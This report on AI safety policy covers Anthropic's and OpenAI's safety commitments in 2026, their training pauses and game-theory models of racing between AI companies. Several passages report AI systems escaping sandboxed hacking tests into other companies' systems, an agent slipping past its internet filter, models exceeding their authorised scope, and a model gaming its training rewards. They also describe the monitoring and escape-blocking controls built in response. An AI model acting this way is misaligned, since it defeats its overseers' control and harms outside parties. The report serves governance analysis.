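The last such change before the rewrite concerned AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. While preparing to drop this commitment, Anthropic did keep a more modest one, made when it launched the previous model, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

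Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. Anthropic no longer promised to stop if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also moved its most demanding security goal into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. That goal was Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to stop states from stealing model weights. Anthropic also dropped the affirmative case, although a similar "strong argument" appears among the recommendations.

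Some commitments still apply whatever Anthropic's rivals do. The company has to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, describe how it monitors its models for sabotage, and have an officer responsible for the policy and an anonymous channel for staff complaints. A third party checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Nobody outside the company can enforce these commitments, and Anthropic can rewrite them as it rewrote the others.

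In return, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explaining why it went ahead with them. The roadmap sets out safety projects, whose goals Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks from other companies' models, its board and the trust that elects most of the directors must approve the report.

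Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April it strengthened the checks on management by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, weakened another check by requiring the company to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who had regular clearance.

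### What each company may do if its rivals are careless

OpenAI has an escape clause as well, in the April 2025 version of its safety framework, which it calls the Preparedness Framework.

| Policy | How rivals' conduct affects the company's duties | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | It may loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency | A reckless developer threatens imminent catastrophe |
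| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | It acknowledges the overall risk and argues for regulation |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | It confirms the facts, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival |
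| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | It must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if its safeguards are weaker than those of uniformly careful rivals | It has clear or strong evidence about its rivals |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's second version because it applies only if a rival has built the dangerous model and OpenAI remains safer than that rival. The second condition requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. OpenAI itself judges whether the change adds to the overall risk.

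Under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and needed a reason to weaken them. The current version starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic has to delay a model only if it learns that its rivals are careful or far behind. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they are. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it leaves that decision to itself.

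OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would rework its framework to cover training as well as release. In September, OpenAI explained why it thought a model called Astra was safe enough to release, relying on its own safeguards and not citing its rivals' behaviour.

### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

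Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky's second reason is the pressure he felt under the old policy to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds. The people who assessed the models worked for the company that would suffer from a pause. His solution in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was to make the consequence less severe, so that staff could describe the risk frankly. Another solution would be to let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic has moved a little toward this with its outside reviews, but its chief executive and the officer responsible for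 the policy still make the decision. The pressure Karnofsky describes is therefore a good argument against letting a company judge whether its own model has crossed a costly threshold, but a weaker argument against having such a threshold.

Karnofsky also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed its escape clause. He decided against it because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and because other developers would have concluded from a last-minute change that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He doesn't think a pause by Anthropic would have encouraged others to join, and he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would have treated it as an opportunity.

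The critics' complaint is mostly about what Anthropic let people believe. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which someone objected that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from changing its mind later. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy's conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

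Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should still be held accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to release a model in breach of the old terms. He also recalls that many people once understood Anthropic to have said it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

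Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what counts as a promise. The written policy always allowed revisions, and Anthropic made this revision openly, before the condition for a pause had arisen. But some people had taken jobs at the company or dropped their objections to it because they expected it to pause, and the revision took away what they had relied on. Outsiders should therefore judge a commitment by how freely the company can change it, regardless of how confidently employees describe it.

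Williams and Freund, who work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one under the old policy would have caused an outcry, whereas a Risk Report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract much less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a commitment it wouldn't follow. They value the new reports most for their information about models that Anthropic uses only internally.

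They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models. Neither would burden the company much. The collective action problem explains why Anthropic won't promise to stop for years, but not why it hasn't made these smaller commitments.

### The threshold Anthropic declared in November

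On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, the kind of threshold that might have triggered a pause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In documentation dated 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

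Anthropic's threshold is met, roughly, when AI progress reaches double its normal pace, or looks set to, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the research, and further acceleration seems likely. Under the old policy, people understood the corresponding threshold to require security against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought could not be achieved in time without something close to a pause. Anthropic has redefined the threshold several times, so it might not have met the old definition. If it did, the commitment to pause would have applied within the same year that the company withdrew it.

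The current policy requires much less. Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all its important AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and have at least one outside expert review what it reports about this. It would have to delay development if it couldn't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point. It would also have to delay if it had strong evidence that all the competitors at or near that point could make such a case, and its own safeguards were weaker than theirs.

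The declaration partly supports Karnofsky's claim about incentives, since Anthropic declared the threshold crossed once it could do so without great sacrifice. But it wasn't especially quick to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the amended prospectus, concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed.

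Anthropic may have had honest doubts in the summer. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but its range was 1.3 to three times, so a fair assessor could have put the figure on either side of the threshold. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that METR's work influenced the declaration. On the day METR published, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was preparing its own report on where it stood against the RSP, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

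Anthropic has done well on its easier promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. The goal was to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, and Anthropic judged the result itself. This is some evidence that the Roadmap keeps projects moving. It can't show whether Anthropic would meet a goal that required it to hold back a profitable model, because the company chose goals it thought it could reach.

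### What the companies stopped in 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Models can often run code or use the internet during RL, so a badly isolated training run can do damage outside the company.

| What the company stopped | Trigger | Length | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
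| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | The break-in at Hugging Face in July | Two weeks | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The break-in, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra | Until 28 August | Restarted, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent that got round internet restrictions on 20 September | No fixed length | To resume when OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
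| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | No fixed length | Planned October release shelved |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Break-ins by Claude models, disclosed on 30 July | Not stated | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | The same break-ins | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August, with some still paused |

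The first pauses came after OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability in July. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks while it improved its isolation and monitoring. It said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure for the delays. It estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

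This pause shows that OpenAI would accept a real cost after its models had harmed another company, but not that it kept a promise. Before the accident, its monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest and had missed some runs that used tools. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

The Astra case is better evidence that companies can keep promises made in advance. On 7 August OpenAI slowed the model's development because it might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. One way to meet the threshold is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing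 one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, and said that this required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

OpenAI declared that its own leading model had crossed a threshold, although that brought delays and extra work. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of this sort of policy. The largest training run restarted three weeks after the first warning, an interval he could fairly call insignificant. OpenAI could also build the safeguards in weeks, while Anthropic thought its own higher requirements might take years. The Astra case therefore suggests that a company may keep a promise when the delay and extra work are limited, but we can't tell from it what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards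 had taken a year.

OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. It gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI is the only source for them.

OpenAI paused training again less than a month after restarting its largest run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past the filter on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a much broader pause, which AP connected with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The stricter controls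 of August had not solved the problem. This time OpenAI made resuming conditional on its own confidence in the new safeguards instead of setting a date, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the condition has been met.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the same weakness. In early September OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the newer version did not do so reliably in internal tests. This is one of the more impressive examples of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned release before the public had seen the model do any harm. But Saachi Jain's statement that the model had not met "the bar" doesn't let outsiders tell whether OpenAI set that bar before or after seeing the results, or whether the next model will have to meet it.

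Anthropic began looking for similar accidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. It reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment had a connection that should have been closed. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

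Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly pausing internal tests, and suspending the riskier reinforcement learning environments. Before resuming, it built a system that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen. It also asked outside testers to check that each environment was sealed, watch every run, and state clearly which targets were out of bounds. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly misaligned its models were.

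Anthropic did not present these pauses as required by its RSP. In February it had removed the policy's references to hacking, which it had never listed as a formal category of risk. The pauses show that a company can restrain itself without an advance promise. They also show how much such a promise can leave out, since the people who wrote the policy had concentrated on other dangers.

### Why they stopped

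The companies say they acted out of concern for safety, but they had other reasons too. The public failures explain much of what happened in August. Both companies paused the kinds of work that had just gone wrong, and resumed most of it after fixing the immediate faults. For most tests, Anthropic had previously reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests had run. Without OpenAI's disclosure, it might have kept running the same tests with the same weaknesses.

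Anthropic had taken some costly steps before anyone knew of the break-ins, so embarrassment does not explain everything it did. In February it threw away three days of training on a model that had started to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its RL environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of those in use, and removed the faulty ones until they were fixed. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the reassignment alongside the August pauses, but Anthropic dates it to April, and most of the teams had met their targets by early summer.

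These earlier steps are the best evidence that Anthropic acts without public pressure, but they also made business sense. A model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, and better security protects trade secrets as well as the public. The same applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, since few businesses want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Fear of liability probably played a part too. A company that knows its models break into other people's computers and carries on regardless gives those people's lawyers a strong argument. OpenAI already faces a class action over Hugging Face. Yet both companies published details that could help a plaintiff. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which a company worried only about lawsuits would have been tempted to keep quiet. But Anthropic was also preparing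 to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons not to hide serious problems from investors.

Fear of regulation explains the publicity better than it explains the engineering. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, and telling officials is a sensible way to discourage them from intervening. But the administration was reluctant to regulate at all, so a two-week pause and an expensive monitoring system seem like more than OpenAI needed to do to avoid regulation. Both companies have also asked for binding rules, and a record of restraint may help them influence those rules.

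All of these motives favored a pause after the break-ins, so we can't tell from the pauses how much each one mattered. That is important for the future because public embarrassment fades, while the prospect of a lawsuit or an unhappy customer remains for as long as the model can do damage.

In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He had given examples in an earlier exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Calvin's contrary evidence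 includes the abandoned pause commitment.

Most of Amodei's examples are decisions Anthropic made when it already faced a problem. Mowshowitz sees more hope in a company taking a stand now than in a promise to take one later, and the events of 2026 mostly support his view. He also promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The six-week delay in November may be too short to meet that condition. A pause of several months, with no recent accident to explain it and a rival about to release a better model, would be much stronger evidence that a company puts safety first.

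## When a company can afford to be safer than its rivals

A company that pauses while a rival prepares a better model pays for the delay and may also lose customers. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its pause commitment. But some safeguards cost little and drive no customers away, so competition doesn't justify skipping all of them. A simple model of two companies helps separate these cases.

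### Two companies and one safeguard

Two similar companies each decide whether to adopt a safeguard or skip it. Their choice depends on four amounts:

- *c* is what the safeguard costs a company that adopts it.
- *g* is the business a company takes from its rival by skipping the safeguard while the rival adopts it.
- *L* is the loss each company can expect for every company that skips, since an accident at one can bring public distrust and new restrictions on both.
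- *p* is the penalty for skipping.

If the rival adopts, a company loses *c* by adopting too. By skipping, it gains *g* but expects to lose *L* and *p*. Adopting is better when *L* + *p* is larger than *c* + *g*. If the rival skips, adopting costs *c* + *g* + *L*, while skipping costs 2*L* + *p*. Taking *L* from both sides gives the same condition. So adopting pays, whatever the rival does, when

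*L* + *p* > *c* + *g*.

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each company starts with a profit of 10. We set *c* = 2, *g* = 3 and *L* = 1.5, with no penalty. The table shows one company's profit.

| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | 8 | 3.5 |
| Company skips | 11.5 | 7 |

Both companies skip the safety measure and make 7 each, although each would make 8 if both adopted it. A company that adopted it alone would drop from 7 to 3.5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

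An expected penalty above 3.5 makes adopting the safety measures the better choice for both companies. If a regulator catches only half of the companies that skip the measures, the fine has to exceed 7.

Now suppose that each company that skips also does harm of 8 to outsiders. A company that adopts spends 2 and prevents losses of 11, 3 to the two companies and 8 to everyone else. (The business worth 3 only moves from one company to the other, so it is neither a gain nor a loss to society.) The companies still skip, because they don't bear the harm to outsiders. They would adopt if liability or a tax made each of them bear more than about 44% of that harm, since 1.5 + 0.44 × 8 is just over 5.

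If the safeguard costs only 0.5 and loses no customers, both companies adopt it without any penalty. But a low cost isn't enough by itself. If *c* = 0.5 and *g* is still 3, both companies skip the safeguard again. A filter may be cheap to run but block so many harmless requests that customers leave, so engineers who want rivals to copy it have to keep both the running cost and the number of wrongly blocked requests low.

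A company can also adopt a safeguard that lowers its profit. In the example, the careful company still makes 3.5, and managers who care about safety may accept that if shareholders can't remove them. But its rival makes 11.5 and can spend the difference on its next model.

### Pledges with a penalty for breaking them

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied whether pledges can solve this kind of dilemma. In their model, two teams race through about 100 rounds of development towards a large prize. Safety precautions cost a team money in every round and slow it down, but a team that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

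The outcome depends on the probability of disaster and on how much faster a careless team moves than a careful one. If the careless team moves *s* times as fast, developers as a group do better with precautions once the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But careful behaviour spreads without enforcement only when that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). At 1.5 times the speed, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, developers as a group would benefit from precautions but don't take them.

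Han and colleagues then let the teams pledge before the race to take precautions, with the pledge binding only if both agree. If a team breaks the pledge, either the other team or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down. A team that imposes the sanction itself also loses some speed. A team that refuses to pledge may take risks without punishment, but it gains little by refusing, because teams that wanted a pledge also drop their precautions when the other side won't make one.

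The pledges worked well in all three zones. When the danger was low, teams openly took risks. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful teams pledged, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher levels of danger, teams acted safely even without a pledge. A rule that punished all unsafe development could discourage useful risk-taking when the danger was low, and weak punishment under that rule left more unsafe development in the middle zone. But when punishment was weak, some teams also pledged and then cheated, and Han and colleagues conclude that sanctions are essential.

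The paper's title may appeal to supporters of self-regulation, but in its model, teams that choose to make a pledge are penalized for breaking it. The result depends on that penalty, and the White House accord has none. The model does offer some support for escape clauses, because its pledges also lapse if the rival won't join. A conditional promise can therefore be useful, but someone other than the company should decide whether the condition has been met.

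The model leaves out harm to outsiders. Its only penalty for a disaster is that the careless team loses its winnings. Adding harm to outsiders would shrink the range of conditions in which risk-taking is best for everyone. In earlier work, the same group also found that the range in which teams are careful without enforcement disappears as more teams join the race.

Han and colleagues contrast AI with vaccines, whose developers can make a large profit only after showing the authorities that their product is safe. An AI developer can usually release its model and profit from it without doing so. In the two-company model, requiring proof of safety before release would remove *g*, because a company that skipped the safeguard could not sell its model.

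### Companies that would race anyway

Karnofsky doubts that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that too many of them don't believe in the danger, or don't care about it, and just want to win. He thought those companies would find it easier to recruit if Anthropic slowed down. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies.

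His objection changes the model so that the companies have different estimates of *L*. Suppose one of them thinks the loss is half as large, at 0.75. It then expects to make 8.5 if both skip and 8 if both adopt, so it would refuse an agreement that its more careful rival wants. The careful company would then make 3.5 if it adopts alone and 7 if it skips too. A penalty could still get the less worried company to adopt, but it would have to exceed 4.25 instead of 3.5. That company would also still adopt the safeguard that costs 0.5 and loses no customers.

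If Karnofsky is right, agreements between companies can achieve less than they could in a prisoner's dilemma, and laws and cheap safeguards matter more. He accepts both conclusions and told Wiblin he saw no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy.

Events since then partly contradict him. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. In July, senior employees of several leading companies had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). These people say they would prefer a slower race, but saying so doesn't commit them to anything. The French developer Mistral disagreed with the call to slow down and accused some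 incumbents of using the moment to "consolidate their market position" (The Indian Express, *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*).

Some AI companies would probably join a safety agreement and others would not. An agreement among the willing companies could reduce the danger while they lead, but it would do less as the others caught up. Karnofsky's view is also convenient for a company that wants to keep racing, since it implies that stopping would do little good.

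### What one company's restraint achieves

Karnofsky's prediction that rivals would hardly slow down depends on what they hope to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the value of all three.

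| What the companies do | Share of computing spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% each | 75% |
| One nearly stops | 0.06% for that company, 35% for each rival | 57% |
| A common rule limits all three | 0.06% each | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves about 27% of the reduction that the common rule does. Gan finds a similar proportion when the restrained company still spends 5% or 10% of its computing on capability research. So in this model restraint by one company helps considerably, though that company gives up most of its chance of the prize. If it restrains itself just a little, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business. Otherwise they speed up.

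These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies chose to spend half their computing on research. The common rule in the table is also close to a complete stop. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule reduces the risk only to 47%.

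The risk rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two companies to 81% with four. Gan also argues that the White House accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. In the model, if every company increased the share of computing it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, they would race faster in response, but the risk would still fall from 75% to about 54%. That is a large improvement for a measure that doesn't limit speed, although Gan doesn't show that the accord would achieve anything close to it.

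### Repeated dealings

AI companies meet the same rivals with every new model, so a company that skips a safeguard today may face retaliation tomorrow. Suppose both companies adopt the safeguard for as long as the other does, and skip it forever once either has skipped. Let *d* be how much a company values next period's profit compared with this period's. It can make 8 in every period by cooperating, or 11.5 once and then 7 forever. Cooperation pays if

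8 ≥ 11.5(1 − *d*) + 7*d*,

which means that *d* must be at least 0.78. If the rival takes two periods to notice, the figure rises to 0.88. Cooperation therefore depends on patience and on catching cheats quickly.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies retaliation in a more realistic race. Two companies can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when this danger is small, but can settle into keeping pace with safety research when it is large. At levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects of the other, and a company can't get the better outcome just by slowing down.

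Only the danger to the companies' own profits matters in this model. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to keep a safe pace if they bore some of society's losses too, which is another argument for liability.

Hidden progress makes cooperation harder, because a company can race in secret with unreleased models and have a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that, at intermediate levels of danger, companies keep to a safe pace only if others would find out about secret progress soon enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay, so Anthropic's agreement with METR might help rivals trust each other as well as inform the public. But METR would have to be able to reveal how far the unreleased models had advanced, and rivals would need the same arrangement.

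Retaliation is also a weak threat against a company that expects to win the race outright with its next model, because it doesn't expect to need its rival's cooperation again. And retaliation comes too late if the first breach causes the catastrophe.

### Buyers who pay for safety and companies with a lead

If buyers prefer the safer product, a company that skips the safeguard loses business to its careful rival. Suppose that business is worth 1, so *g* is −1. The safeguard still costs 2, but *c* + *g* is now 1, which is less than the expected loss of 1.5, so both companies adopt it.

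Some companies have a stronger incentive to invest in safety than others. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. In this model, competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the supplier may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work brings to others. Frontier companies are in the supplier's position when they sell their models to other businesses.

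A company with a clear lead also loses less by being cautious, because its customers are less likely to leave for a worse product. In the two-company model, a leader that loses no customers has *g* = 0. It still skips the safeguard, because the cost of 2 exceeds the expected loss of 1.5 from an accident, but a penalty of just over 0.5 would now be enough to make it adopt the safeguard. If the leader's expected loss is also higher, say 2.5, it adopts the safeguard without a penalty.

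Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader may pause and let its rival catch up if both will then keep to a safe pace. Against a rival that will always race, slowing down may only waste the lead. In one of their worked examples, the leader earns only about 1.5% less by slowing down for a while than by racing throughout. Managers who cared about safety might well accept such a loss. But the leading US companies are often only months apart, so few can count on a long lead.

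### What competition law allows

The two companies in the model would both gain from agreeing to adopt the safeguard. But competitors also gain from agreeing to raise prices or hold back better products. The model doesn't include the customers harmed by such agreements, whom competition law exists largely to protect.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, and that even a compelling safety reason is unlikely to make it legal. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. A promise to slow down together is therefore much riskier legally than joint safety research in which each company still sets its own timetable.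 A federal law on cooperative research gives only partial protection against antitrust claims.

Amodei proposed three steps, and the second runs into this problem. First, he asked companies to admit outside evaluators, which each can do alone. Second, he wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support, perhaps including antitrust waivers. The third step was an international agreement.

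Six days after he published the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the essay and the other leaders' public replies, and that customers will get less for their money. Huamani reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their claims are unproven, and public agreement with an essay may not amount to a contract or conspiracy. But the lawsuit complicates the cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh describe, which requires each company to let its rivals know that it will slow down if they do.

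*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was hostile to the request, and other officials saw no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any company with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets competitors share technical information about cyberthreats. That statement is a useful template for warning rivals about a new jailbreak, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on when to release a model.

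Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. But many wanted guidance from the agencies, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Such guidance would help companies that want to cooperate on a specific safeguard but fear a government lawsuit, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

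Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is right about safeguards that a company can afford to adopt alone. For more expensive ones, an exemption would let willing companies make an agreement, but it wouldn't oblige Karnofsky's racers to join. A law that imposed the same duty on every developer would bind the racers too, without requiring the companies to agree among themselves.

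## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Researchers have measured how well some other industries handled a conflict between profit and safety like the one AI companies face. The American chemical and nuclear power industries each set up a safety programme after an accident at one company damaged the reputation of the rest. The chemical programme had no real penalty for members who did nothing, and its members cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. The nuclear operators seem to have done much better, though the evidence is thinner.

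### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company couldn't repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

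Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but set their own targets. Andrew King and Michael Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

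King and Lenox could check the results because the law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. Since large plants and certain kinds of plant naturally pollute more, they estimated what a plant of each size and type would normally emit, and then calculated

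relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

They averaged this figure across each company's plants and counted a fall from one year to the next as an improvement.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme in 1990. Over the next six years, members improved more slowly than similar non-members. The gap was small, about a tenth of the usual spread in companies' annual results. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. One possible explanation is that campaigners and officials turned their attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

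The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox credited this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

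### Why weak performers joined

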